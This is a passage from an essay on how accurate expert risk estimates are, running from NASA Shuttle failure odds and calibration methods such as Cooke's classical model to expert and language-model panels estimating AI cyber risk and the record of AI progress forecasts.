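However, the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at various points in the programme, and put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared these results with earlier studies in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

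| Basis of the figure | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early study by Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Early study by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| Actual losses over 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| Hamlin's reconstruction of the first flight | 1 in 12 |

If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, NASA would have had a 12% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the reconstruction is too pessimistic, which is possible because the analysts already knew about both accidents. Either way, the engineers were off by a factor of about eight at most, and the managers by more than a thousand. This is fairly good evidence for listening to specialists rather than to those responsible for keeping a project on schedule. It is weaker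 evidence for formal studies, which did not reliably beat the engineers' rough figure.

Feynman thought the managers had mistaken past success for proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had partly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

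NASA also accepted cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The rules for certifying aircraft engines count a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA made these decisions through formal Flight Readiness Reviews. Feynman found that the reviews had gradually become less strict, because reviewers who had accepted a risk on one flight took that flight's success as a reason to accept the risk again.

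Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of the Space Shuttle's main engines causing a mission failure at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Neither of the shuttle's two fatal accidents began in the main engines, so the flight record is not enough to tell who was right. Even if the true figure had been 1 in 100, there would have been a 26% chance of no such failure in 135 flights. But NASA employed people who thought the risk was much higher than the official figure, and their estimates did not change it, which suggests that a review body gains little from better estimates unless it acts on them.

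### Why estimates for new machines come out too low

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a complex machine by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways its parts can fail, work out which combinations would lead to a disaster, give each failure a probability, and add up the results. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that these assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its faults. A new rocket still has design errors and installation mistakes.

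Cross and Vesely looked at the first two flights of new rockets since 1980 by developers with at least five earlier successful launches. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. For a hypothetical new rocket with more engines than average, they estimate a risk of about 1 in 7 on the first flight, falling to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. An assessment of the mature rocket that is roughly right for the hundredth flight could therefore understate the risk of the first by a factor of ten.

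Assessments also leave out failures that nobody has thought of or taken seriously. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger flight, the Shuttle's total risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. For the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed very quickly, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Delta rocket, the two were almost the same. Its engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of the ten launches of its first year.

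The gap therefore seems to depend a lot on how new a design is and how rushed its builders are. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding nothing to the known risk of a system that has flown at least 125 times and whose risk has levelled off. They suggest adding up to nine times the known risk if an organisation puts cost and schedule well ahead of safety, works under extreme time pressure, and scales a technology well beyond what it understands. Some of these conditions seem to apply to frontier AI development, but a multiplier fitted mostly to rockets is not much help there because there is no reliable estimate of the known risk to multiply.

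Nuclear power has a similar record. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the American nuclear regulator published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melts at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000. The study had left out the main causes of two of them, the inadequate control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and the operators' actions at Chernobyl. Only Fukushima came from a known type of risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor years is close to the prediction. The comparison is rough, because the prediction was for American reactors and one accident is not much data. But it suggests that the engineers were good at estimating the risks they considered but failed to consider some important ones.

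Even people who know about a cause of failure may forget to allow for it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and estimated what share of failures each reason caused. The last category was "all other problems". One group saw a diagram without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, so their estimate for "other" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to missing branches. They surely knew about ignition problems, but did not think of them when the diagram left them out.

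How analysts break down a problem can matter more than the data they use. A review of expert judgement published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes an exercise in which eight teams assessed the same backup water system for a reactor. Their highest estimate of its chance of failure was 25 times the lowest. After the teams compared their qualitative analyses, the ratio rose to 36. It fell to 9 when they used the same diagram of possible faults, and to nearly 1 when they also used the same data. The final agreement doesn't show that they were right, since the diagram they shared could have left out a possible fault.

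### Predicting when an embankment would fail

Most of these comparisons rely on hindsight. Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke avoided this problem in a 1970s test using the MIT trial embankment, part of a highway project through tidal marshes north of Boston. They asked experts to predict how much more fill the embankment could take before its clay foundation gave way. The experts had detailed geological data, test drilling results, and measurements from before and during the filling, which they could use in their own models. Then the builders added fill until the embankment failed, at 18.7 feet.

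Slovic and colleagues report that seven internationally known geotechnical engineers estimated how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they all had the same data about the same clay, so one unusual feature of the site could have misled everyone. The result is therefore closer to evidence from one miss than from seven independent ones.

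Larger tests have found similar results. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who scores experts on questions with known answers, asked ten experts about the reliability of space systems. The NRC review reports that 35 of their 80 ranges missed the true value. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing it, so about eight should have missed. People without special knowledge make the same mistake. According to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a classic experiment found that people's 50% ranges missed the true value twice as often as they contained it.

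Experts do better when asked for a typical value. The NRC review describes a study that compared engineers' estimates of repair times at nuclear plants with the plants' records. The average estimate was within a factor of four of the recorded average in 11 of 12 cases, and it was too high in nine, which is the safer direction. But the engineers underestimated how much repair times varied from one plant or component to another. Christian (2004) says in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* that engineers who work with soil and rock also usually get the average trend right but understate the uncertainty, which is a problem for safety because disasters usually come from the extremes.

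### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying experts' errors, and Gary Klein for studying their skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when each of them was right. They concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. People can learn these regularities even when luck affects the outcome. Poker players, for example, can learn good play because it wins more often.

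Weather forecasting meets these conditions very well. Forecasters repeatedly make the same kind of forecast with good data, they soon find out whether it rained, and their employers reward accuracy. American forecasters have given probabilities of rain since 1965. The NRC review cites an analysis of 17,514 rain forecasts by professionals in Chicago, whose calibration was nearly perfect.

This skill is surprisingly narrow. In another study in the NRC review, weather forecasters gave probabilities for the average temperature over the next few days and the total rain over five days. They were about as badly calibrated as non-experts answering almanac questions. The forecasters were used to giving a single probability of rain, but here they had to spread their probabilities over a range of possible values.

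Long experience without clear feedback may make people more confident but no more accurate. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* points out that practice reduces overconfidence when feedback is immediate and unambiguous, but that life rarely provides such feedback. Rare disasters provide hardly any, and experts learn as little as legislators do from a few years without one. In slides in the *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021), the engineer Gregory Baecher advises never asking experts for the probabilities of rare events. He says it is usually better to build a model and ask experts for its inputs.

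Some AI safety review work plausibly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A tester who tries to get a model to ignore its safeguards usually learns within minutes whether an attempt worked, and can make thousands of attempts. Someone who predicts a new model's benchmark score finds out whether they were right as soon as the test has run. People who check whether a filter has blocked a harmless biology question can also get a lot of practice, if a biologist tells them when they are wrong. But developers release new models every few months, so the patterns a tester learned from an old model may no longer hold.

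Predicting how much a model will help novices in a laboratory is harder to practise, because a good trial may take over a year. Estimating how many people will attempt an attack, or how likely a model is to cause an unprecedented catastrophe, does not meet the conditions at all. The rain forecasters' trouble with temperatures suggests that a review body would need separate evidence of skill at each task.

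### When the reasoning behind a small number is wrong

Some safety arguments end in extremely small probabilities. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), argue that such a number says little unless the reasoning behind it is extremely reliable. One of their examples is the claim that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

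P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The calculation in a safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the analysts refined their calculation to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. To bring the second term down to one in a billion, they would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in a million, and few arguments about a new technology are that reliable.

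The formula would have helped NASA estimate the Shuttle's risk. Suppose an official in 1985 was 90% sure that the managers' reasoning was sound, and thought that if it was not, the Shuttle would fail as often as earlier rockets, 1 time in 25. The official should then have put the risk at about 1 in 250 and rejected the managers' estimate, despite mostly trusting their reasoning.

Very small probabilities are sometimes justified. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, has no doubt that events experts call one-in-a-million have happened more often than that, even when the experts calculated the figure. But he accepts that a lottery ticket can have a one in a hundred million chance of winning, because the sellers would go broke if the mathematics were wrong. The reasoning behind the lottery's odds is simple and many draws have tested it, so it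 is very unlikely to be flawed.

The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. For the Shuttle, the record of earlier rockets gave a reasonable figure. For a disaster with no precedent, somebody has to guess, and a critic who guesses high enough can make any technology look dangerous. A project may also be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The formula is therefore better for checking very small risk estimates than for producing new ones. It gives reviewers a good reason to spend more time looking for mistakes in an argument than refining its final figure.

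### How experts improve safety with poor estimates

Engineers can make a machine safer by fixing faults such as cracked blades, even if they don't know how likely the machine is to fail. Feynman reports that the Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, including tests. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, because the engineers studied each failure and fixed what they could. Estimates of the risk from the engines still ranged from 1 or 2 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

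Several rocket programmes followed this pattern. Benjamin and colleagues find that the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each unexpected cause of failure once they found it. These repairs may also protect against dangers the engineers had not considered. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA photographed the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also show damage from tiny meteoroids.

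Risk assessments can show where to spend money before anything goes wrong. Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023) describes how the Panama Canal Authority asked its own specialists to list threats to its dams, locks and slopes. They listed 600, ranked them on rough scales of likelihood and damage, and chose a few dozen for detailed study. The ranking would have been the same if every estimate had been five times too low, because it depended only on how the threats compared. Baecher writes that this work allowed the Authority to reduce risk while controlling costs.

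This is encouraging, but Baecher gives no figure for the accidents the Authority avoided, and there is no similar, unassessed canal for comparison. A ranking also cannot help with a danger missing from the list. Baecher warns that many failures come from unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, which the standard methods are bad at finding because they examine the parts of a system separately.

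Hamlin also thinks that a comprehensive risk assessment is an effective way to find the main sources of danger, and calculates that NASA eventually reduced the Shuttle's risk almost tenfold. But the risk barely fell in the first 25 flights, and the large improvements came only after the accidents had made the main dangers obvious. Fixing things after they fail works well for an engine on a test stand, but much less well for preventing a disaster that must not happen even once, because experts have to learn from near misses instead. NASA had many near misses with the O-rings, and its reviewers took them as evidence that the Shuttle was safe.

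## How experts are tested, weighted and combined

Organisations that need expert estimates usually look for people with long experience, good qualifications and the respect of their colleagues. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such people give more accurate answers. The study used six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Their experience ranged from almost none to 50 years.

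The participants briefly described their careers and then privately rated how well they expected everyone in the room, themselves included, to do on a set of test questions. People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even where most participants had only just met. More experienced people got higher ratings.

Each participant then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. The ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the workshops. The participants next saw one another's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator, and answered again in private. Average accuracy improved substantially in all six workshops. In five of them, the average of the group's second answers was about as good as the first answers of its most highly rated member, or better. This comparison slightly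 favours the group, because the highly rated member had not yet heard the discussion.

These results count against choosing reviewers by reputation, and against Coady's argument that a follower's trust in an expert is evidence about the expert. The workshop participants knew the field and agreed about who was good at it, but an outsider could have learned very little from their agreement about whose answers to believe.

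The study probably understates the value of status, because scores based on five to ten questions are noisy and noise hides real correlations. Pooling the six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.2 in favour of the higher-rated experts, which is weak but may be real. All the questions were about quantities in the life sciences, whereas a safety reviewer also has to notice what an argument has left out, and experience may matter more for that. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat laypeople on facts within their field. Credentials therefore seem a reasonable basis for deciding whom to invite, but a poor one for deciding whose estimate should count most. Every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and the only way to find that person was to test everyone.

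### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Structured expert judgement is a fixed procedure for questioning experts, scoring them and combining their estimates. The best-known version is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

An analyst mixes the questions that matter with test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon find out. If the experts have to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good test question would ask for a recent figure that an official report will publish next month. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

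These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall into the four ranges in roughly these proportions. Write s for the proportions that actually occur. The gap between s and p is

I(s, p) = sum over the four ranges of s ln(s/p),

which is zero if the two match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert is well calibrated and there are N test questions, the quantity 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value of this test, meaning the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A high score is good.

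Here are two experts who each answer ten questions:

| | Below the lowest number | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest number | 2N·I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true answers | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For the careful expert, I(s, p) = 0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Nobody can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall into some of the ranges. The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true values but contained only four.

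Small differences between good scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who scores 0.83, and a second who gives the same answers except that four of the middle numbers are exactly right. The second expert scores only 0.39, because when a middle number equals the true value, the method counts the true value as falling in the range below it. Analysts therefore mostly check whether a score is above a threshold, often 0.05.

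An expert could also get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore has an information score, which measures how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than a flat distribution. The analyst takes a background range that covers every expert's answers, with a margin of 10% on each side. The information score for one question is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the expert's four ranges, where p is the probability assigned to a range and r is the share of the background it takes up. The analyst averages this score over the questions. If the background is 0 to 100 percent, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

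Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries several cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answers do best on the test questions. In practice, the weights depend mostly on calibration scores, which typically vary by a factor of about ten thousand within a small panel, while information scores vary by a factor of a few.

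The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, which differs from averaging the endpoints of their ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe one expert who is 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely, whereas averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges possible.

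Suppose the legislators' committee scored its two witnesses this way. If only the nonprofit researcher passes the cut-off, the combined estimate is her 1% a year, and if only the company researcher passes, it is his 0.01%. The test can therefore change the combined estimate by a factor of a hundred, so it matters a lot how often the wrong person passes.

Cooke (2013) calculated this in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* for a badly overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The space systems experts in the test described earlier performed similarly. With ten questions, such an expert scores below 0.05 only 54% of the time and has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one. With five questions, that chance rises to 24%. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane think most studies should have at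 least 15.

### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on these tests. About three quarters of the 530 experts that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert would score that low about one time in twenty, and even the badly overconfident expert in Cooke's calculation would do so only about half the time.

Combining experts helps a great deal, even without weights. Hanea and Nane calculated three combinations for each of 74 studies, including one that counted all experts equally. Fewer than 7% of the combinations scored below 0.05. One reason is that averaging experts who are overconfident in different directions produces a suitably wide distribution.

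It is harder to show that weighting experts by their scores works better than weighting them equally, because the true answers to the questions that matter usually remain unknown for years. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore used only the test questions, which had known answers, from 33 studies whose sponsors included the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's test questions, scored the weighted combination of the experts' answers on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did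 better in 42.

The gain from weighting is mostly in precision. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the weighted combinations had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54) but were much more informative. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about double, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. This trade is probably worth accepting for someone who wants a usable best estimate, but it is less attractive for a safety reviewer, who cares most about the extremes and may prefer a wide range that includes a disaster to a narrow one that leaves it out.

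Much of the benefit for best estimates also comes from asking experts for ranges and combining them into one distribution, which requires no test questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as the error from the performance-weighted one. Combining the distributions with equal weights therefore reduced the error by about a third, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

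Some researchers have found less benefit from the weights, or none. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the classical model does on new questions, removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

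Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert says that heads has a probability of 80%, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. Removing one tail from the record leaves one extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The critic then scores this combination on the tail that he removed. The same happens with every toss, because removing an observation always shifts weight towards the experts who predicted it badly.

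This seems to be a good objection to the critics' method, and tests that hold back more questions have generally favoured the weights. But Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the large recent tests, and all the studies come from people who chose to use it. A separate team led by Justin Eggstaff also found that the weights did better, in 45 of 62 mostly older studies. But equal weights did better in the study Colson and Cooke call San Diego, no matter how they split the questions.

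Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts' scores differ only because of luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median for the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would put it there about half the time. Some people therefore seem to be consistently better than others at judging uncertainty, at least on one set of questions in one sitting. The forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters also relied on the idea that some people are consistently better and, as Colson and Cooke point out, in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants.

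### Getting more from discussion

In the Delphi method, which needs no test questions, experts answer separately and anonymously and give their reasons. They then see the others' answers and reasons and can revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to dominate, and sharing reasons shows when people disagree only because they understood a question differently.

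The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first research the questions and answer privately, then discuss the results with a facilitator and answer privately again. They don't have to reach consensus, and an analyst averages their final answers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking in this order tends to reduce overconfidence, perhaps because people consider the extremes before they settle on a best guess.

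In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded and on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They divided 76 participants at random into eight groups, collected their answers remotely, and scored them after the events. The groups' averages almost always beat individuals' answers, and the second round improved both. This is a better model for safety review than a test of existing facts, because the participants had to predict outcomes that nobody could look up.

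After discussion, the experts' second answers are no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. Experts can also converge on a shared mistake, as the eight teams assessing the reactor's water system might have done. A review body that uses these methods should probably publish both rounds of answers, so that others can see how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

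### Expert panels on AI risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the IDEA protocol to AI. The researchers built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates the expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change these quantities in one of the models. In that model, criminals attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

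The researchers asked about hypothetical AI systems of increasing ability. Each expert read a description of a hacking task from a standard benchmark, assumed that an AI could solve that task and all easier ones, and estimated quantities such as how many criminals would then attempt an attack. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of ability, with a range and reasons for each. This takes weeks or months, but the experts can do it in advance. Researchers can then use a new model's benchmark score to estimate its risk, until models solve the hardest task and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

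The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. But the pattern fits the biological weapons case, where there is also very little data on how many people will attempt an attack.

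The experts also differed in how they handled their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's has some reason to give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

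The study did not test its nine experts on questions with known answers, so nobody can tell which of them were well calibrated, and the analysis gives them all equal weight. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree, which helps a review body decide what to investigate next.

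The same group did run a small test of whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is not much evidence, but the test takes little effort, and a review body could plant a few errors in the documents it sends to its members.

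*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025 with a much larger panel of 272 experts, on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and the estimate for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. Both estimates fell to about 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

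These numbers sound alarming, and a legislator could easily misread them. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. One estimate cited by Murray and colleagues puts the damage from cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars already, so AI might cross the financial threshold without causing anything most people would call a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent, the estimates would imply at least an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and the study did not include a question about the total. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

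The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, as with the Panama Canal's list of threats, but even the ranking depends on the question. When the experts were asked to name the three risks that worried them most, they spread their votes widely, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by estimated severity. A panel of 272 people reduces the effect of any one person's odd opinion, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

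### Language models as panel members

Nine experts provided the estimates for one of the nine cyberattack models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible numbers.

The language model's estimates could be compared with the human experts' on the ransomware risk model. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these estimates together, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated a smaller increase in risk for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, which makes little sense when the more capable AI can do everything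 the other can.

This does not show that the humans were right, because nobody has an answer to score either them or the language model against, and the model may have exaggerated less. The model's five characters agreed with one another more than the humans did, but their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion because the same model played all five.

Newer models are much more capable and may well estimate better. They are also easier than human experts to test for the classical model, because an analyst can put thousands of questions to a language model at very little cost, though the answers must not have been in its training data. Enough questions would nearly eliminate the effect of luck, which is a problem in tests of human experts. A review body could at least use a language model as a check on its human panel, although there is an obvious objection to letting an AI company's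 model help judge whether the company's next model is safe.

### Finding questions to test AI experts on

Two problems make it hard to do for AI what Cooke did for other fields. Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that few experts know both AI and a particular area of risk, and that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI that could be used to check a risk model.

The shortage of experts may be the easier problem. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed had panels of 4 to 21 people, so a panel of nine would be enough. Reluctance to sit a test may not be a great obstacle either, since only one of the 124 people at Burgman's workshops refused to hand over their estimates. When a problem spans several fields, Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own test questions. Virologists could estimate which laboratory steps would stop an amateur, and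 machine learning researchers what the next model will be able to do.

Some parts of this work have good test questions. A review body could ask experts to predict how a model will score on a benchmark before anyone has run it, or how many of a hundred attempts will get past a new filter, and check the answers within days. But Hanea and Nane advise that test questions closely resemble the questions that matter, in both subject and form. They mention studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. So benchmark questions are a poor test of who can estimate the number of attackers.

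Separate panels would also mean that neither the virologists nor the machine learning researchers were tested on how much a model with a given virology score helps a novice at the bench. The laboratory trial with 153 participants is one of the few sources of answers to that question, and it cost $1.9 million. One trial can supply several test questions, such as how many people in each group will complete each step. But the answers would tend to be correlated, so an expert who misjudged the participants' general ability would get most of them wrong. Fifteen separate trials would make a much better test but would cost nearly $30 million.

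## How accurate experts have been about AI

Researchers have collected forecasts about AI for years, and enough of these can now be checked against what happened to give a rough record of how accurate experts are. A safety reviewer may have to forecast what the next model will be able to do, estimate how much harm it would cause, or examine a finished model for faults. Most of the record is about forecasting progress. There is some evidence on estimating harm, mainly from biology, and very little on examining finished models.

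### Forecasting progress

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams, and then tried to persuade each other.

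By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
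| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities would. But better language models raise all four scores at once. If a single surprise explains all four outcomes, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

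The experts may also simply have been more optimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In all of these cases the experts predicted faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

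Across the 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Most legislators are probably closer to the educated public than to experts or superforecasters, so this is fairly good evidence that legislators should not rely on their own forecasts.

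Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still at best slightly more accurate than assuming no change, and no more accurate than extending the trend. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a disaster scores very well until one happens, so it is of little use to a safety reviewer.

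Forecasters have done better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had worked on or studied AI, but few had more than five years' experience.

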